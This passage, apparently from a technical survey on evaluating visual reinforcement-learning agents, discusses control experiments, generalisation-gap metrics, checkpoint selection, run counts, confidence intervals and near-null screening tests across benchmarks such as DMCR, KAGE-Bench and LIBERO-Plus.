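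If a new agent trained only on the altered images succeeds, those images contain enough information for the task, but there may still be no single rule that works for both appearances. To check, the tester has to train another agent on a random mixture of the two. If that agent also succeeds, the original agent could have learned a rule that works for both. Like the agent with the sliding camera, though, it may have failed because it lacked practice, not because it relied on decoration.

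KAGE-Bench has something close to this control for one change, apparently by accident. In one pair, agents train with a circle as their character and are tested with a skeleton. In other pairs, agents train with the skeleton. The groups trained with the skeleton averaged success rates between 0.60 and 0.97, so images with the skeleton clearly contain enough information for an agent to play the game. Cherepanov and colleagues report no agents trained on the altered images for the most damaging changes, such as noise backgrounds and large colour shifts.

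### What agents learn from the altered images

Grigsby and Qi ran this control for whole appearances. In the walking task, they trained agents from scratch on the default look and on three other looks that they considered representative. CURL and SAC+AE, which give the network an extra learning task to help it interpret images, performed well on all four looks. SAC+AUG, which trains on slightly shifted copies of each image, collapsed early in training on one of them. For comparison, agents trained only on the default look kept 3 to 4 per cent of their walking score across DMCR's full range of appearances.

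CURL and SAC+AUG were also compared on a second task, swinging a ball into a cup, with the default look and more than 60 others. The task seemed only slightly harder to learn with the new looks. Together, these results make it unlikely that missing information explains most of the drop in performance in DMCR, though the walker results cover only three looks, which is a small sample.

These looks changed every factor at once, so they are not an exact control for a test of one factor. A body colour that stands out against the new floor could still match the default floor, which a test of body colour alone would use.

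Stone and colleagues trained agents on a whole range of altered images. Compared with agents that had never seen the changes, these agents did better under camera changes and much better under background changes, but training on colour changes made little difference. The table shows what two of their methods achieved at the "easy" level, as a percentage of the score without any changes. The agents met the same kind of change in training and testing, and it either stayed fixed during an episode or drifted:

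| Change | SAC+RAD, fixed | SAC+RAD, drifting | QT-Opt+RAD, fixed | QT-Opt+RAD, drifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, β = 0.1 | 79 | 72 | 88 | 80 |
| Colour, β = 0.1 | 74 | 80 | 92 | 97 |
| Background, 4 videos | 41 | 75 | 60 | 87 |

The background row is the most informative. In the fixed condition the agent sees one frame of a video for the whole episode, and in the drifting condition the video plays. SAC+RAD kept 75 per cent of its score with moving backgrounds but only 41 per cent with still ones. Missing information can't explain this gap, because both conditions draw on the same videos and a still picture hides no more of the robot than a moving one. Stone and colleagues suggest that the drifting condition helps because the agent sees more varied images during training.

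A more recent control uses robot policies called vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and learn mostly by imitation. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that changes the camera, lighting and other properties of simulated manipulation tasks. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used its camera test. The starting policy, trained with only the normal camera, succeeded in 91.1 per cent of trials with that camera and 16.8 per cent with moved cameras.

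They then reset the simulator to states stored in recorded demonstrations and rendered each state twice, once from the normal camera and once from a moved one. This gave them 338,575 pairs of images, with the same correct action for both images in a pair. Policies trained on these pairs succeeded in 79.8 per cent of trials with moved cameras and 93.6 per cent with the normal one. The images from the moved cameras therefore contained enough information to succeed in most of the trials that the original policy had failed, and a single policy could handle both kinds of view.

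### When the fresh agent fails too

If a new agent trained on the altered images fails, the images may lack the necessary information, or they may contain it in a form that the agent could not learn to use with that training method.

Several of the results above favour the second explanation. SAC+AUG collapsed on one of the walker's appearances, but CURL and SAC+AE learned from the same appearance, so the images contained the necessary information. Huang and colleagues trained further policies on the same pairs of images for the same number of steps, with an added penalty for predicting different actions from the two images of a pair. Success with moved cameras rose from 79.8 to 87.2 per cent, so at least 7.4 points of the earlier shortfall must have come from how the policies learned.

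Training can also fail by chance. In KAGE-Bench's nine filter pairs, all the agents trained on unfiltered images, with ten training runs per pair. Their average success rate on those images ranged from 0.60 to 1.00 across pairs, with an overall average of 0.83. The reported standard errors are about what we would expect if most runs either mastered the game or failed completely. If so, about one run in six fails even on ordinary images. A single failed run on altered images is therefore weak evidence that the images are the problem, but three failures in a row would happen by chance only about once in 200 attempts.

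If repeated runs fail, a tester can try other training methods, as Grigsby and Qi did, or train a decoder on the altered images. If either works, the images contain the necessary information, but if both fail, the cause remains unknown. When Stone and colleagues combined all three changes at the "medium" level and let them drift, agents trained under those conditions scored barely better than in a "blind" condition, where a backwards-facing camera showed nothing relevant to the task. We can't tell from the scores alone how much a better method could have recovered.

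A real camera's view can hide details that no training will recover. Huang and colleagues tested their policies on a physical robot that had to take a pair of headphones off a stand. With cameras in new positions, the policies trained with the added penalty still failed in 16 of 30 trials. The failures clustered near the moment of contact, when the new views hid the thin headband.

### A second camera can bypass the test

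Even a carefully built visual change is a weak test if the agent can get the same information from another input. Many robot arms use two cameras, a scene camera beside the table and a wrist camera that moves with the arm. The camera test in LIBERO-Plus moves only the scene camera, so a policy that receives both images still has one familiar view.

Fei and colleagues tested two versions of a model called OpenVLA-OFT, one with a scene camera and a wrist camera and one with only the scene camera. Without any changes to the environment, they succeeded in 97.1 and 95.3 per cent of trials respectively. When the scene camera moved, the version with the wrist camera succeeded in 59.7 per cent, but the version without it fell to 16.8 per cent. (Huang and colleagues' starting policy, a different model, also scored 16.8 per cent by coincidence.) The version without the wrist camera did better when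 the robot's arm started in a new position, succeeding in 43.7 per cent of trials against 37.2 per cent for the other.

In another experiment, Fei and colleagues replaced the scene camera's image with a black frame and left the wrist image alone. Three models still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of trials. With both images black, success rates fell almost to zero. A policy like these could therefore score fairly well in a test that moves the scene camera without using that camera's image correctly.

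For this reason Huang and colleagues masked the wrist camera in both training and testing. Masking it only in testing would have introduced a second change, because the policy would have lost an input it had learned to use. As they point out, the masking means their success rates aren't comparable with ordinary LIBERO-Plus results. It also doesn't suit every test. Someone who wants to know whether a particular robot will keep working after its scene camera is knocked should leave the wrist camera on, since the robot will be using it.

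The same check applies to every other input. Huang and colleagues' policies still receive direct readings of the robot's own position, which stay accurate however the camera moves. A policy therefore has little need to read the arm's pose from an image, and the test mainly measures whether it can locate the objects around the arm.

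## Scoring the loss in performance

A single-factor test gives two scores for the same agent, one with the training visuals and one with a single factor changed. The difference between them is the generalisation gap, which researchers report either in points of return or as a share of the training score.

### Absolute and normalised gaps

Let J_train be the agent's average return with the training visuals and J_test its average return with the changed ones. If the test uses many appearances, J_test is the average over all of them. The absolute gap is

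J_train − J_test

Grigsby and Qi divide this by the training return, so that they can compare agents that start from different levels:

E_G = (J_train − J_test) / J_train

The two measures can give very different impressions. In DMCR's Cheetah task, a simulated animal earns reward for running fast. Grigsby and Qi trained agents with the default camera and then tested them with slightly moved cameras:

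| Agent | Default camera | Moved camera | Absolute gap | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURL | 202.3 | 157.9 | 44.4 | 22% |
| SAC+AUG | 712.7 | 259.3 | 453.4 | 64% |

SAC+AUG lost ten times as many points as CURL and nearly three times as large a share of its score. With the moved camera, it still ran better than CURL, scoring about 100 points more.

The normalised gap is the right measure of how much of an agent's skill depends on the camera staying put. The absolute gap measures how much reward a robot would lose if its camera were knocked. Someone choosing between the two agents for a machine whose camera will move should compare their test scores, which favour SAC+AUG. Readers can work out all three measures if a paper reports both the training and test scores. A gap reported alone can make a bad agent look good, because an agent that has learned nothing will score about equally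 badly in training and testing.

The normalised gap also treats zero as the score of a useless agent, which isn't always right. In DMCR's pole-balancing task, SAC+AE, CURL and SAC+AUG scored 212, 233 and 219 when every visual factor changed at once. Such similar scores suggest that an agent can get about 200 points there without controlling the pole. SAC+AUG's normalised gap in that test is 78 per cent, but if 200 points require no skill, it lost 98 per cent of the points it had earned by skill.

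*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual remedy for Atari games, which is to rescale scores so that a random agent gets 0 and an average human gets 1. A tester can do something similar by subtracting a random agent's score from J_train in the denominator.

Dividing by the training return fails when returns are negative, as in KAGE-Bench. When Cherepanov and colleagues removed the colour from the game's images, the average return fell from −9.3 to −602.6, for which the formula would give a "loss" of −6,380 per cent. They therefore report the return gap in points and use percentages only for distance and success.

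### When return and distance hide a failure

An episode of the KAGE-Bench game counts as a success if the character travels at least 490 units, out of roughly 500 in a perfect run. Across the nine pairs that apply a filter to the image, such as altered brightness, shifted colours or added noise, the average distance fell from 431.2 to 380.6, a loss of 11.7 per cent, while the success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.11. Most episodes ended short of 490 units, but many came close, so the drop in average distance understates how often the agents failed.

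Distance can even rise while success falls. In the pair that randomly changes the colours at every step, average distance rose from 407.2 to 421.1 while success fell from 0.80 to 0.07. The published averages and standard errors fit a group of ten training runs in which eight mastered the game and two barely moved, covering about 36 units each. If so, even if the eight good runs had all covered the full 500 units with the colour changes, the other two would have needed about 105 each to bring the average up to 421.1. The extra distance must therefore have come from agents that had never learned the game, perhaps because the changing colours stopped them repeating a useless action.

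Return has a different weakness, which comes from how the game awards points. The agent earns 0.2 points for each new unit of distance. It loses 10 points for each step on which it presses jump, 5 for each step without horizontal movement and 0.1 for every step. Every episode lasts 500 steps. Travelling the full 490 units earns only 98 points, about what the agent loses by pressing jump on ten steps.

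In the test with colourless images, average distance fell by 63 units, which accounts for about 13 of the 593 points lost. The other 580 or so must have come from extra jumping and standing still, the equivalent of 58 needless jumps per episode. Success fell from 1.00 to 0.02, but a reader who saw only the return could not tell whether the agents had stopped finishing the level or had finished it while jumping too much.

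Cherepanov and colleagues also measured a policy that acts at random, which makes a useful comparison with the blind right-and-jump policy mentioned earlier:

| Policy | Success rate | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.00 | −3,892 |
| Always right and jump | 0.59 | −5,000 |

Pressing jump on all 500 steps reduces the return by 5,000 points, so the right-and-jump policy scores lower than the other policy, even though it is the only one that ever finishes the level.

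A success rate of 0.55 therefore does not prove that an agent can see where it is going. In one pair, agents trained as a teal circle and tested as a pink line succeeded at that rate. Their return of −351 rules out constant jumping, so they must have chosen when to jump. For this reason, Cherepanov and colleagues recommend reading success together with return.

Average return can understate the loss in performance even when it is measured relative to a random policy. When the background changed from black to noise, the agents' average return fell from −111 to −1,979. The random policy's return was −3,892, so the agents kept about half of their advantage over it, but their success rate fell from 0.90 to 0.01.

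A small gap can also mean that the agents failed in both environments, which Cherepanov and colleagues report for some of their pairs. A tester can identify these cases by setting a minimum training score in advance and separately reporting the runs that fall below it. That rule uses only training results, so it doesn't bias the test.

### Choosing which checkpoint to score

Researchers save copies of an agent, called checkpoints, during training. The agent's score on changed visuals can rise and then fall while its training score keeps improving, so the measured gap between the two scores depends on which checkpoint they test.

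Cherepanov and colleagues tested each run about five times during training, with 128 episodes per environment each time. For each run, they kept the highest value of every metric separately for the training and test environments, then averaged these maxima over ten runs. They wanted to find out whether a method could close a gap in principle. They argue that picking any one checkpoint would be arbitrary because the best one for generalisation differs from run to run, and that the maxima give an "upper envelope" on what the method can achieve.

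The cost falls on anyone who has to deploy one agent. Suppose a run produces these success rates (the numbers are invented):

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training visuals | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Changed visuals | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Taking the maximum of each row gives 1.00 and 0.60, a loss of 40 per cent, but no checkpoint has both scores. A developer who has never seen the changed visuals would sensibly choose checkpoint 5 and lose 80 per cent. Finding checkpoint 2 requires the test results, which the developer won't have before deployment.

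Taking the maximum also inflates scores through luck. If five checkpoints all had a true success rate of 0.50, scores measured over 128 episodes would typically be off by about 0.044 in either direction, and the best of the five would average about 0.55. Training scores close to 1.00 have little room to rise in this way, so taking the maximum tends to make gaps look smaller. This makes KAGE-Bench's mild gaps harder to trust but strengthens its worst results, since agents whose best checkpoints averaged 0.01 on noise backgrounds had no good checkpoint to choose.

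An agent's best score during training isn't comparable with another agent's score at the end of training. Agarwal and colleagues found that CURL's published Atari results were the best of ten evaluations during training. CURL had appeared to beat an older method called DER, but DER scored far higher than CURL when they scored it the same way.

An alternative is to test the last checkpoint. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many software packages return the final policy by default, although it is not guaranteed to be the best one found. Choosing the checkpoint with the best training score isn't safe either. For image classifiers, *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) concludes that no rule based only on data from the training conditions can guarantee accuracy in new ones without further assumptions. Still, both rules give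 the score that a developer with no access to the new visuals would get.

A developer who has some examples of the changed visuals can use a few to choose the checkpoint and test on the rest. With DMCR, the developer could use 20 floors to choose the checkpoint and test on 100 others. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains language-model agents to work in a computer terminal, similarly chooses checkpoints on validation tasks and uses the benchmark only for the final scores.

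Two other papers measured how much the rule for choosing a checkpoint matters. *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a ship-navigation benchmark, originally chose checkpoints on the test data. It then chose them on October data instead and scored both sets of checkpoints on November and December data. Methods swapped ranks only where the gap between them was smaller than the spread between training runs. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), on training language models, compared the best checkpoint with one at a fixed point in training. Picking the best added 1.98 points for the existing methods and 1.71 for the new ones. The main results held, but several differences of less than a point reversed. Neither paper tested visual changes, where the training score may be a poorer guide to the test score, so the choice of rule could matter more there.

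### Why 300 episodes are not 300 results

Grigsby and Qi tested each agent in 300 episodes, with three starts for each of 100 appearances. Scores vary because training the same method again produces a different agent, and because some appearances and starting positions are harder than others. All 300 episodes use the same trained agent, so they can't show how another training run would turn out. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes the extreme case as "one experimental unit, observed a million times".

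The standard error measures how far an average is likely to be from its true value. Suppose R training runs each face the same V visual seeds, with E separate starts per seed. If the three sources of variation simply add up, the standard error of the average test score is

SE = √( σ²_run/R + σ²_visual/V + σ²_start/(R·V·E) )

where each σ is the standard deviation from one source. Take made-up values of 100 points between runs, 150 between appearances and 60 between starts:

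| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 run, 100 appearances, 3 starts each | 101 |
| 1 run, 100 appearances, 30 starts each | 101 |
| 5 runs, 100 appearances, 3 starts each | 47 |
| 20 runs, 100 appearances, 3 starts each | 27 |

Adding four training runs halves the standard error, while using ten times as many episodes has no visible effect on it. Treating the 300 episodes of a single run as independent would give a standard error of about 9, less than a tenth of the true value.

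The right calculation depends on the question. A company that has already chosen one trained agent doesn't care how other runs might have turned out, so it can drop the first term, which leaves a standard error of 15. That is still larger than 9 because the three episodes in each appearance share the same floor or background. A KAGE-Bench pair with a single changed appearance has no sample of appearances to average over, so its result applies only to that change, no matter how many runs are added.

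### A standard error from five runs

Grigsby and Qi average their scores over five runs but print no error bars beside them. The five runs below are invented to resemble SAC+AUG's Cheetah result:

| Run | Default camera | Moved camera | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 150 | 550 |
| 2 | 720 | 420 | 300 |
| 3 | 690 | 240 | 450 |
| 4 | 740 | 330 | 410 |
| 5 | 710 | 160 | 550 |

The average gap over the n = 5 runs is 452. The runs differ from it by 98, −152, −2, −42 and 98. Squaring these differences, adding them and dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives 11,020, whose square root is the standard deviation, s = 105. The standard error is s/√n = 105/√5 = 47.

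To calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the standard error multiplied by a value from the t distribution, which allows for the small sample. For five runs that value is 2.78, so the interval is 452 ± 130, or 322 to 582. These five runs would establish that moving the camera lowers performance but leave the size of the loss quite uncertain.

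Because the calculation subtracts within each run before averaging, the gap can be more precise than the scores themselves. KAGE-Bench reports a standard error for each score but none for the gap, so the gap can look less certain than it is. In the test with skeleton distractors described earlier, for example, the success rates of 0.70 and 0.69 each have a standard error of 0.15, which is what we would expect if three of the ten runs had failed to learn the game at all. Such runs fail in both environments and add nothing to the gap, so the true uncertainty about the 0.01 drop may be far smaller than 0.15. Checking this would require the scores of the individual runs.

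Five training runs is a common number, but recent guidance treats it as either the minimum or too few. *SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers on reinforcement learning for cybersecurity and found that 38 did not discuss multiple training runs. It recommends at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* gives ten as the practical minimum.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, illustrates how much extra training runs reduce the uncertainty in an average score. The researchers trained every baseline 20 times in eight environments. With two runs, the 95 per cent interval was about plus or minus 90 per cent of the average score. This fell to 40 per cent with three runs and 22 per cent with five, and further runs narrowed it only a little. In two environments the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because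 the first few runs happened to produce similar scores.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the existing results. For visual tests, the resampling has to follow how the episodes are grouped. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, resamples training runs with replacement, then test items within each run, and repeats this 10,000 times. A DMCR tester could resample runs and then visual seeds, keeping each seed's three episodes together. The bootstrap can't make up for having too few runs, however. Agarwal and colleagues found that confidence intervals for a single Atari game needed at least 20 to 30 runs to be reliable, while intervals for an average over many games needed only five to ten.

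"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to outliers than the ordinary mean. In a test for overfitting, however, the bottom quarter may contain the agents that collapsed under the new visuals, so a tester who uses it should also report every run's score.

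These problems affect the methods compared above. Agarwal and colleagues re-examined published results for methods including CURL and SAC+AE on six DeepMind Control Suite tasks. Once they allowed for uncertainty, most methods did not consistently rank above the ones they had been reported to beat. That analysis covered scores with unchanged visuals, and a gap between two scores combines the uncertainty of both.

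### Measuring the noise floor

Even with no visual change, two tests of the same agent will give slightly different averages because the starting positions differ. The typical size of this difference is the noise floor. To measure it, the tester runs the agent with the training visuals on one set of dynamics seeds, then on a fresh set, and subtracts one average from the other. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Repeating this with more sets of seeds shows how large these chance differences can get.

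The repeat should use the same numbers of episodes as the real test. Grigsby and Qi use 100 starts for the unchanged visuals and 300 episodes for the changed ones. If scores have a standard deviation of 60 points between starts, as in the example above, the accidental gap has a standard deviation of √(60²/100 + 60²/300), or about 7 points. A measured loss of less than about 14 points could easily be luck. This matters most for changes that should barely affect the agent.

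That figure assumes 300 separate starts. If a tester reuses the same three starting positions for all 100 appearances, differences in how easy those positions are don't average out, and the standard deviation rises to about 35 points. Running the unchanged visuals from the same three positions removes most of this error, because an easy start then raises both scores.

The noise floor covers only random variation in testing. *Credit Where It Matters* repeats its whole evaluation three times on one fixed checkpoint, and notes that the resulting spread describes only that checkpoint. A loss well above the noise floor shows that a particular agent performed worse, but only further training runs can show whether the method tends to produce such agents.

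Grigsby and Qi's published DMCR results give two different average scores for CURL at catching a ball in a cup with unchanged visuals, 815.6 in one table and 822.5 in another, without explanation. If the two figures come from separate tests of the same five agents, the difference of about 7 points shows how much scores can vary without any visual change.

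## Screening for extreme overfitting with changes that should not matter

A performance loss is easiest to interpret when a competent agent should have none. Testers can therefore choose a change so slight and so irrelevant to the task that any loss clearly above the noise floor suggests a problem. Grigsby and Qi included reflectance, the visibility of the robot's reflection on the floor, in DMCR for this purpose.

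The reflectance setting has its full effect only in Cheetah and no effect in seven of the ten domains. Grigsby and Qi proposed the screen but reported no result from it in their paper. Their main results cover lighting, camera, body colour, floor, background and all factors together, but not reflectance alone. They also give no figure for how much of the image the setting changes in Cheetah.

A reflection works for this test because it moves with the robot. An agent could learn to read the robot's pose from the reflection instead of the body, just as the agent in the two-pixel example could read the state from the decorative pixel. Making the reflection slightly fainter is like lowering θ slightly below 1.

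### The two-pixel agent at θ = 0.98

In that example, one pixel shows the state s, the other shows θs, and every pair of weights that sums to −1 gets a perfect score in training, where θ = 1. Setting θ to 0.98 dims the decorative pixel by 2 per cent. The agent's output becomes (w₁ + 0.98w₂)s, and its average loss is ½(0.02w₂)², compared with 0.5 for an agent that does nothing.

| Weights | Output at θ = 0.98 | Cost at θ = 0.98 | Cost at θ = −1 |
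|---|---|---|---|
| (49, −50) | 0 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| (0, −1) | −0.98s | 0.0002 | 2 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.99s | 0.00005 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 0) | −s | 0 | 0 |

In training, the agent with weights (49, −50) gets the right answer, 49s − 50s = −s, by subtracting one large number from another. The screen detects this overfitting because dimming the second pixel by 2 per cent changes the result to 49s − 49s = 0, so the agent stands still and performs as badly as if it had never trained.

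The agent with weights (0, −1) passes even though it ignores the plain pixel and relies wholly on the decorative one. Its cost of 0.0002 is 0.04 per cent of an idle agent's cost. For SAC+AUG's Cheetah score of about 713 points, that proportion would be 0.3 points, far below the gap of about 7 points that, as calculated earlier, can arise by chance in a test of 300 episodes. Only a much larger change, such as θ = −1, reveals this agent's mistake.

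The same formula shows how sensitive an agent must be to fail. If the tester tolerates a cost of up to 0.025, or 5 per cent of the idle agent's cost, an agent fails at θ = 0.98 only if the magnitude of w₂ exceeds about 11. At θ = −1, the threshold is about 0.11. Failing under the slight change is therefore strong evidence of extreme sensitivity, but passing rules out only the worst cases.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce weights like (49, −50) in a linear agent. Song and colleagues note that in least-squares problems, gradient descent from zero converges to the solution with the smallest weights, which here is (−0.5, −0.5). Gradient descent never changes the difference between the two weights, so an agent could reach (49, −50) only if its weights started 99 apart. Deep networks have no such guarantee, so only tests on trained agents can show whether any are this sensitive.

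### Comparing actions instead of returns

A tester can learn more from a slight change by looking at the agent's actions. The tester records a set of latent states, renders each one with and without the change, and compares the network's outputs. When θ falls from 1 to 0.98, the output of the agent with weights (0, −1) moves from −s to −0.98s. This 2 per cent shift is fifty times the 0.04 per cent shift in its cost. Dividing the change in output (0.02s) by the change in the decorative pixel (−0.02s) gives −1, the weight the agent puts on that pixel.

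Both images show the same state, so random differences in starting position don't affect this comparison. Grigsby and Qi used a similar method for floors, rendering one state with hundreds of floor patterns and measuring how much the output of the image-processing part of the network varied. If an agent ignored the floor completely, this output would not vary.

The method has two limits. A real network isn't linear, so its response to a faint change may not predict its response to a strong one. A shift in the output also doesn't always hurt performance, since a walking robot may correct a slightly wrong movement at the next step. The return is therefore still needed to measure whether the agent can do its job.

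### Four ways a change can be "small"

Testers may expect no loss from a change for quite different reasons, and a loss then means different things:

| Change | Effect on the pixels | Example | What a loss would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact null | None | Reflectance switched on in Cartpole | Noise or a fault in the test code |
| Near-null | Slight | A fainter reflection in Cheetah | Extreme sensitivity |
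| Large but irrelevant | Large | A new floor texture | Reliance on the old appearance |
| Adversarial perturbation | Slight, but chosen to do harm | A pattern computed from the network's weights | Weakness against an attacker |

An **exact null**, a change that leaves the images identical, can reveal faults in the test program. If Cartpole's images are the same with reflectance on and off, the agent can't react to the setting, so a clear drop in score must have another cause. For example, the program may have loaded a different checkpoint or repeated each action a different number of times than in training. Grigsby and Qi's agents repeat each action eight times in Cartpole but only twice in Walker, so a program that used one value for every task would lower some scores without any visual change. Grigsby and Qi call the reflectance change "very small or non-existent" in most environments,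 so a tester should compare the images pixel by pixel before treating it as an exact null.

Single-factor tests usually make a **large but irrelevant** change. A competent agent should ignore this kind of change too, but failure is much less surprising because the new images look very different from those in training.

An **adversarial perturbation** can alter the image as little as a near-null change does, but someone has searched for it. Grigsby and Qi's agents receive frames of 84 by 84 pixels, and one colour frame of that size contains 21,168 numbers. Suppose a linear agent gives each number a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If a tester raises or lowers every number by one level at random, most of the effects cancel, and the output typically moves by about 1.5. If an attacker who knows the weights chooses the direction for each number, the effects add up and the output moves by 212, about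 145 times as far.

An agent can therefore cope with any slight change it is likely to meet by accident and still be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, so passing a near-null test does not show that it can withstand an attacker. A tester who tries hundreds of tiny changes and reports only the most damaging one is also searching for a weakness, as an attacker does, so it is better to choose the change in advance.

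### A faint picture behind the robot

Stone and colleagues provide evidence that slight visual changes can seriously harm an agent's performance. They trained agents on six ordinary control tasks, then blended frames from unfamiliar videos into the sky behind the robot. Each background pixel became β times the video pixel plus (1 − β) times the original sky pixel. At β = 0.1, the change is faint. A sky pixel of 60 and a video pixel of 160 combine to give 70, and no background pixel can change by more than about 26 levels out of 255.

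The best methods averaged between 801 and 836 points without distractions, but a blending weight below 0.1 was enough to halve their scores. Whether the video played or stood still made little difference. Recolouring objects halved the same agents' scores only at a colour setting of 0.6, which allows changes of up to 153 levels in each colour channel. The size of a change in pixel levels is therefore a poor guide to how much it lowers the score.

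Stone and colleagues suggest a possible reason in their description of the original tasks. The camera, lighting and background never vary, so every change in the image comes from a change in the task's state. An agent trained on such images never has to learn that some changes are irrelevant to the task.

The result has a weakness as a near-null test because Stone and colleagues averaged the scores over all six tasks, and in four of them the transparent floor described earlier may account for part of the loss. The score at β = 0, with the transparent floor but no video, would separate the floor's effect from the video's. The cheetah and the walker kept their solid floors, so their separate scores would be the clearest evidence.

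### One extra rectangle in Breakout

The largest losses come from an older experiment in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (Gamrian and Goldberg, 2018). Gamrian and Goldberg trained an agent to play Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They then added shapes to the picture without changing how the game works. Adding one brick-sized rectangle cut the agent's score from 302 to 3.

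To find out whether the agent could still play, they trained a second network to translate frames of the altered game back into the original style. They passed the translated frames to the agent without training it any further:

| Added to the picture | Score | Score with translated frames |
|---|---|---|
| One rectangle the size of a brick | 3 | 362 |
| A square that moves between three positions | 0 | 300 |
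| Green lines in the background | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines on the left | 0 | 338 |

The translator had only the altered frames, so those frames must have contained enough information to play well. New agents trained from scratch on the rectangle version reliably scored over 300, which supports this. The original policy also still worked, since it scored at least 300 once the translator made the frames look familiar. The scores in the last column are best cases, however, because Gamrian and Goldberg used the game score to choose which version of the translator to keep.

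Even if the agent mistook the rectangle for a brick, which it resembles, that can't explain a score of 3, because a player who made the same mistake would still return the ball.

The translator left the ball out of some frames and smudged or omitted bricks in others, but the agent still scored well, so not every small error in the picture broke the policy. Selecting translators by score probably helped, since it favoured those whose mistakes did little harm.

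These losses also differ from the timer problem in Sonic. An agent could learn to use the timer because it was on screen throughout training and correlated with reward, but no agent could have learned to rely on the rectangle, which never appeared in training. The Breakout agent's problem is more like the one in the sliding-camera example, where the landmark never moved in training, so the agent never learned how to respond when it did. Likewise, the Breakout agent never learned how to respond to an unfamiliar shape. A near-null test can detect both learned reliance on a visual feature and failure to handle an unfamiliar change, but it doesn't distinguish them. Dimming something already in the image, such as a reflection, tests learned reliance more directly than adding something new.

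### Shields that move by one pixel

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) introduced HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on Atari games that includes even smaller changes. One variation shifts the protective shields in Space Invaders one or three pixels to the right, which people often fail to notice. The shift also slightly changes the area the shields protect, so it isn't purely visual, but its effect on the game is tiny.

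Every type of agent tested scored lower overall on a set of about 30 variations across 17 games. The set also includes stopped cars, a new maze and missing enemies, so the overall drop doesn't show how much a one-pixel shift lowers scores. Visual sensitivity is one of several plausible causes of the drop.

HackAtari's more useful contribution to screening is a way to decide which changes should not matter. Gamrian and Goldberg judged for themselves that the added shapes would not matter to a human player. Blüml and colleagues instead recruited 128 people, let them practise a game for 10 to 15 minutes, and measured their scores on the original and then on a variation. If people score as well on the variation, it has not made the game harder for a player who understands it. But people have a lifetime of visual experience, so their success doesn't show that an agent could have learned the same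 skill from the training images alone.

### Mild pairs as sanity checks

Cherepanov and colleagues also use harmless changes to separate agents that fail to generalise from agents that can't play. They deliberately kept some easy pairs in KAGE-Bench as sanity checks. If an agent does well in an easy pair's test environment, it can play and the test is working, so its failures on other pairs need another explanation.

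In the mildest of these pairs, agents train alone and are then tested in a level with bystanders drawn from 27 kinds of character. The success rate was 0.80 in both environments, and the average return barely changed, from −219.2 in training to −218.6 in testing.

This is a weaker test of vision than it seems. Each bystander covers at most 384 of the image's 16,384 pixels, or 2.3 per cent. By default, a level is 2,048 pixels long and contains 5 to 20 bystanders, and the screen shows 128 pixels of that length at a time. If the benchmark used these defaults and spread the bystanders evenly, fewer than one would be on screen on average. In a second pair, where the bystanders follow the camera and stay in view, success fell from 0.90 to 0.77, a loss of 14.4 per cent. When these bystanders were all skeletons, like the agent's own character, the loss was 31.4 per cent. They can also jump and they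 move with the camera, so time on screen may not be the only reason the results differ from those of the first pair.

Some changes that alter far more of the image are just as harmless. Agents trained with three background photographs had a success rate of 0.97 with those photographs and 0.98 with a new one.

KAGE-Bench also shows that passing one test proves little about how an agent will handle other visual changes. The success rate of agents trained as a skeleton against a black background fell from 0.95 to 0.01 when the background turned purple. The bystander test, which apparently used the same set-up, did not reveal this weakness.

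### Running a screen

The tester first chooses a change that neither alters the task nor hides anything the agent needs, such as dimming a shadow or reflection, or shifting the colour of a distant object by a few levels. Comparing a matched pair of changes can reveal more than testing one alone. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for Breakout that recolours either the bricks, or the score display and the wall above the bricks, changing a similar number of pixels each time. If the agent performs worse only when the bricks change, it is reacting to something that matters in the game, but if both changes harm its performance equally, it may be sensitive to any change at all.

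Next, the tester measures how much the pixels change by comparing images of the same latent states with and without the change. Two useful measures are the share of pixels that differ and the average difference over the whole image. If a fainter reflection changes 5 per cent of the pixels by 10 levels each, the average difference is 0.5 levels out of 255. The tester should measure at the resolution the network receives, because shrinking a frame can blur or erase a one-pixel shift. If no pixel differs, the test is an exact null.

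Before seeing any results, the tester then sets a tolerated loss, which must be larger than the noise threshold or agents will fail by chance. For an agent that scores 700 points, with the noise threshold of 14 points from the earlier example, 5 per cent, or 35 points, would be a reasonable limit. An agent fails if the whole confidence interval for its loss lies above 35 and passes if the whole interval lies below. If the interval includes 35, the tester needs more data.

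The **number of training runs** matters when the tester is screening a training method and not one finished agent. Suppose the true loss is zero and the measured loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 40 points. For an 80 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the average loss is below 35 points, the standard formula gives

n ≈ ((1.64 + 0.84) × 40 / 35)² ≈ 8

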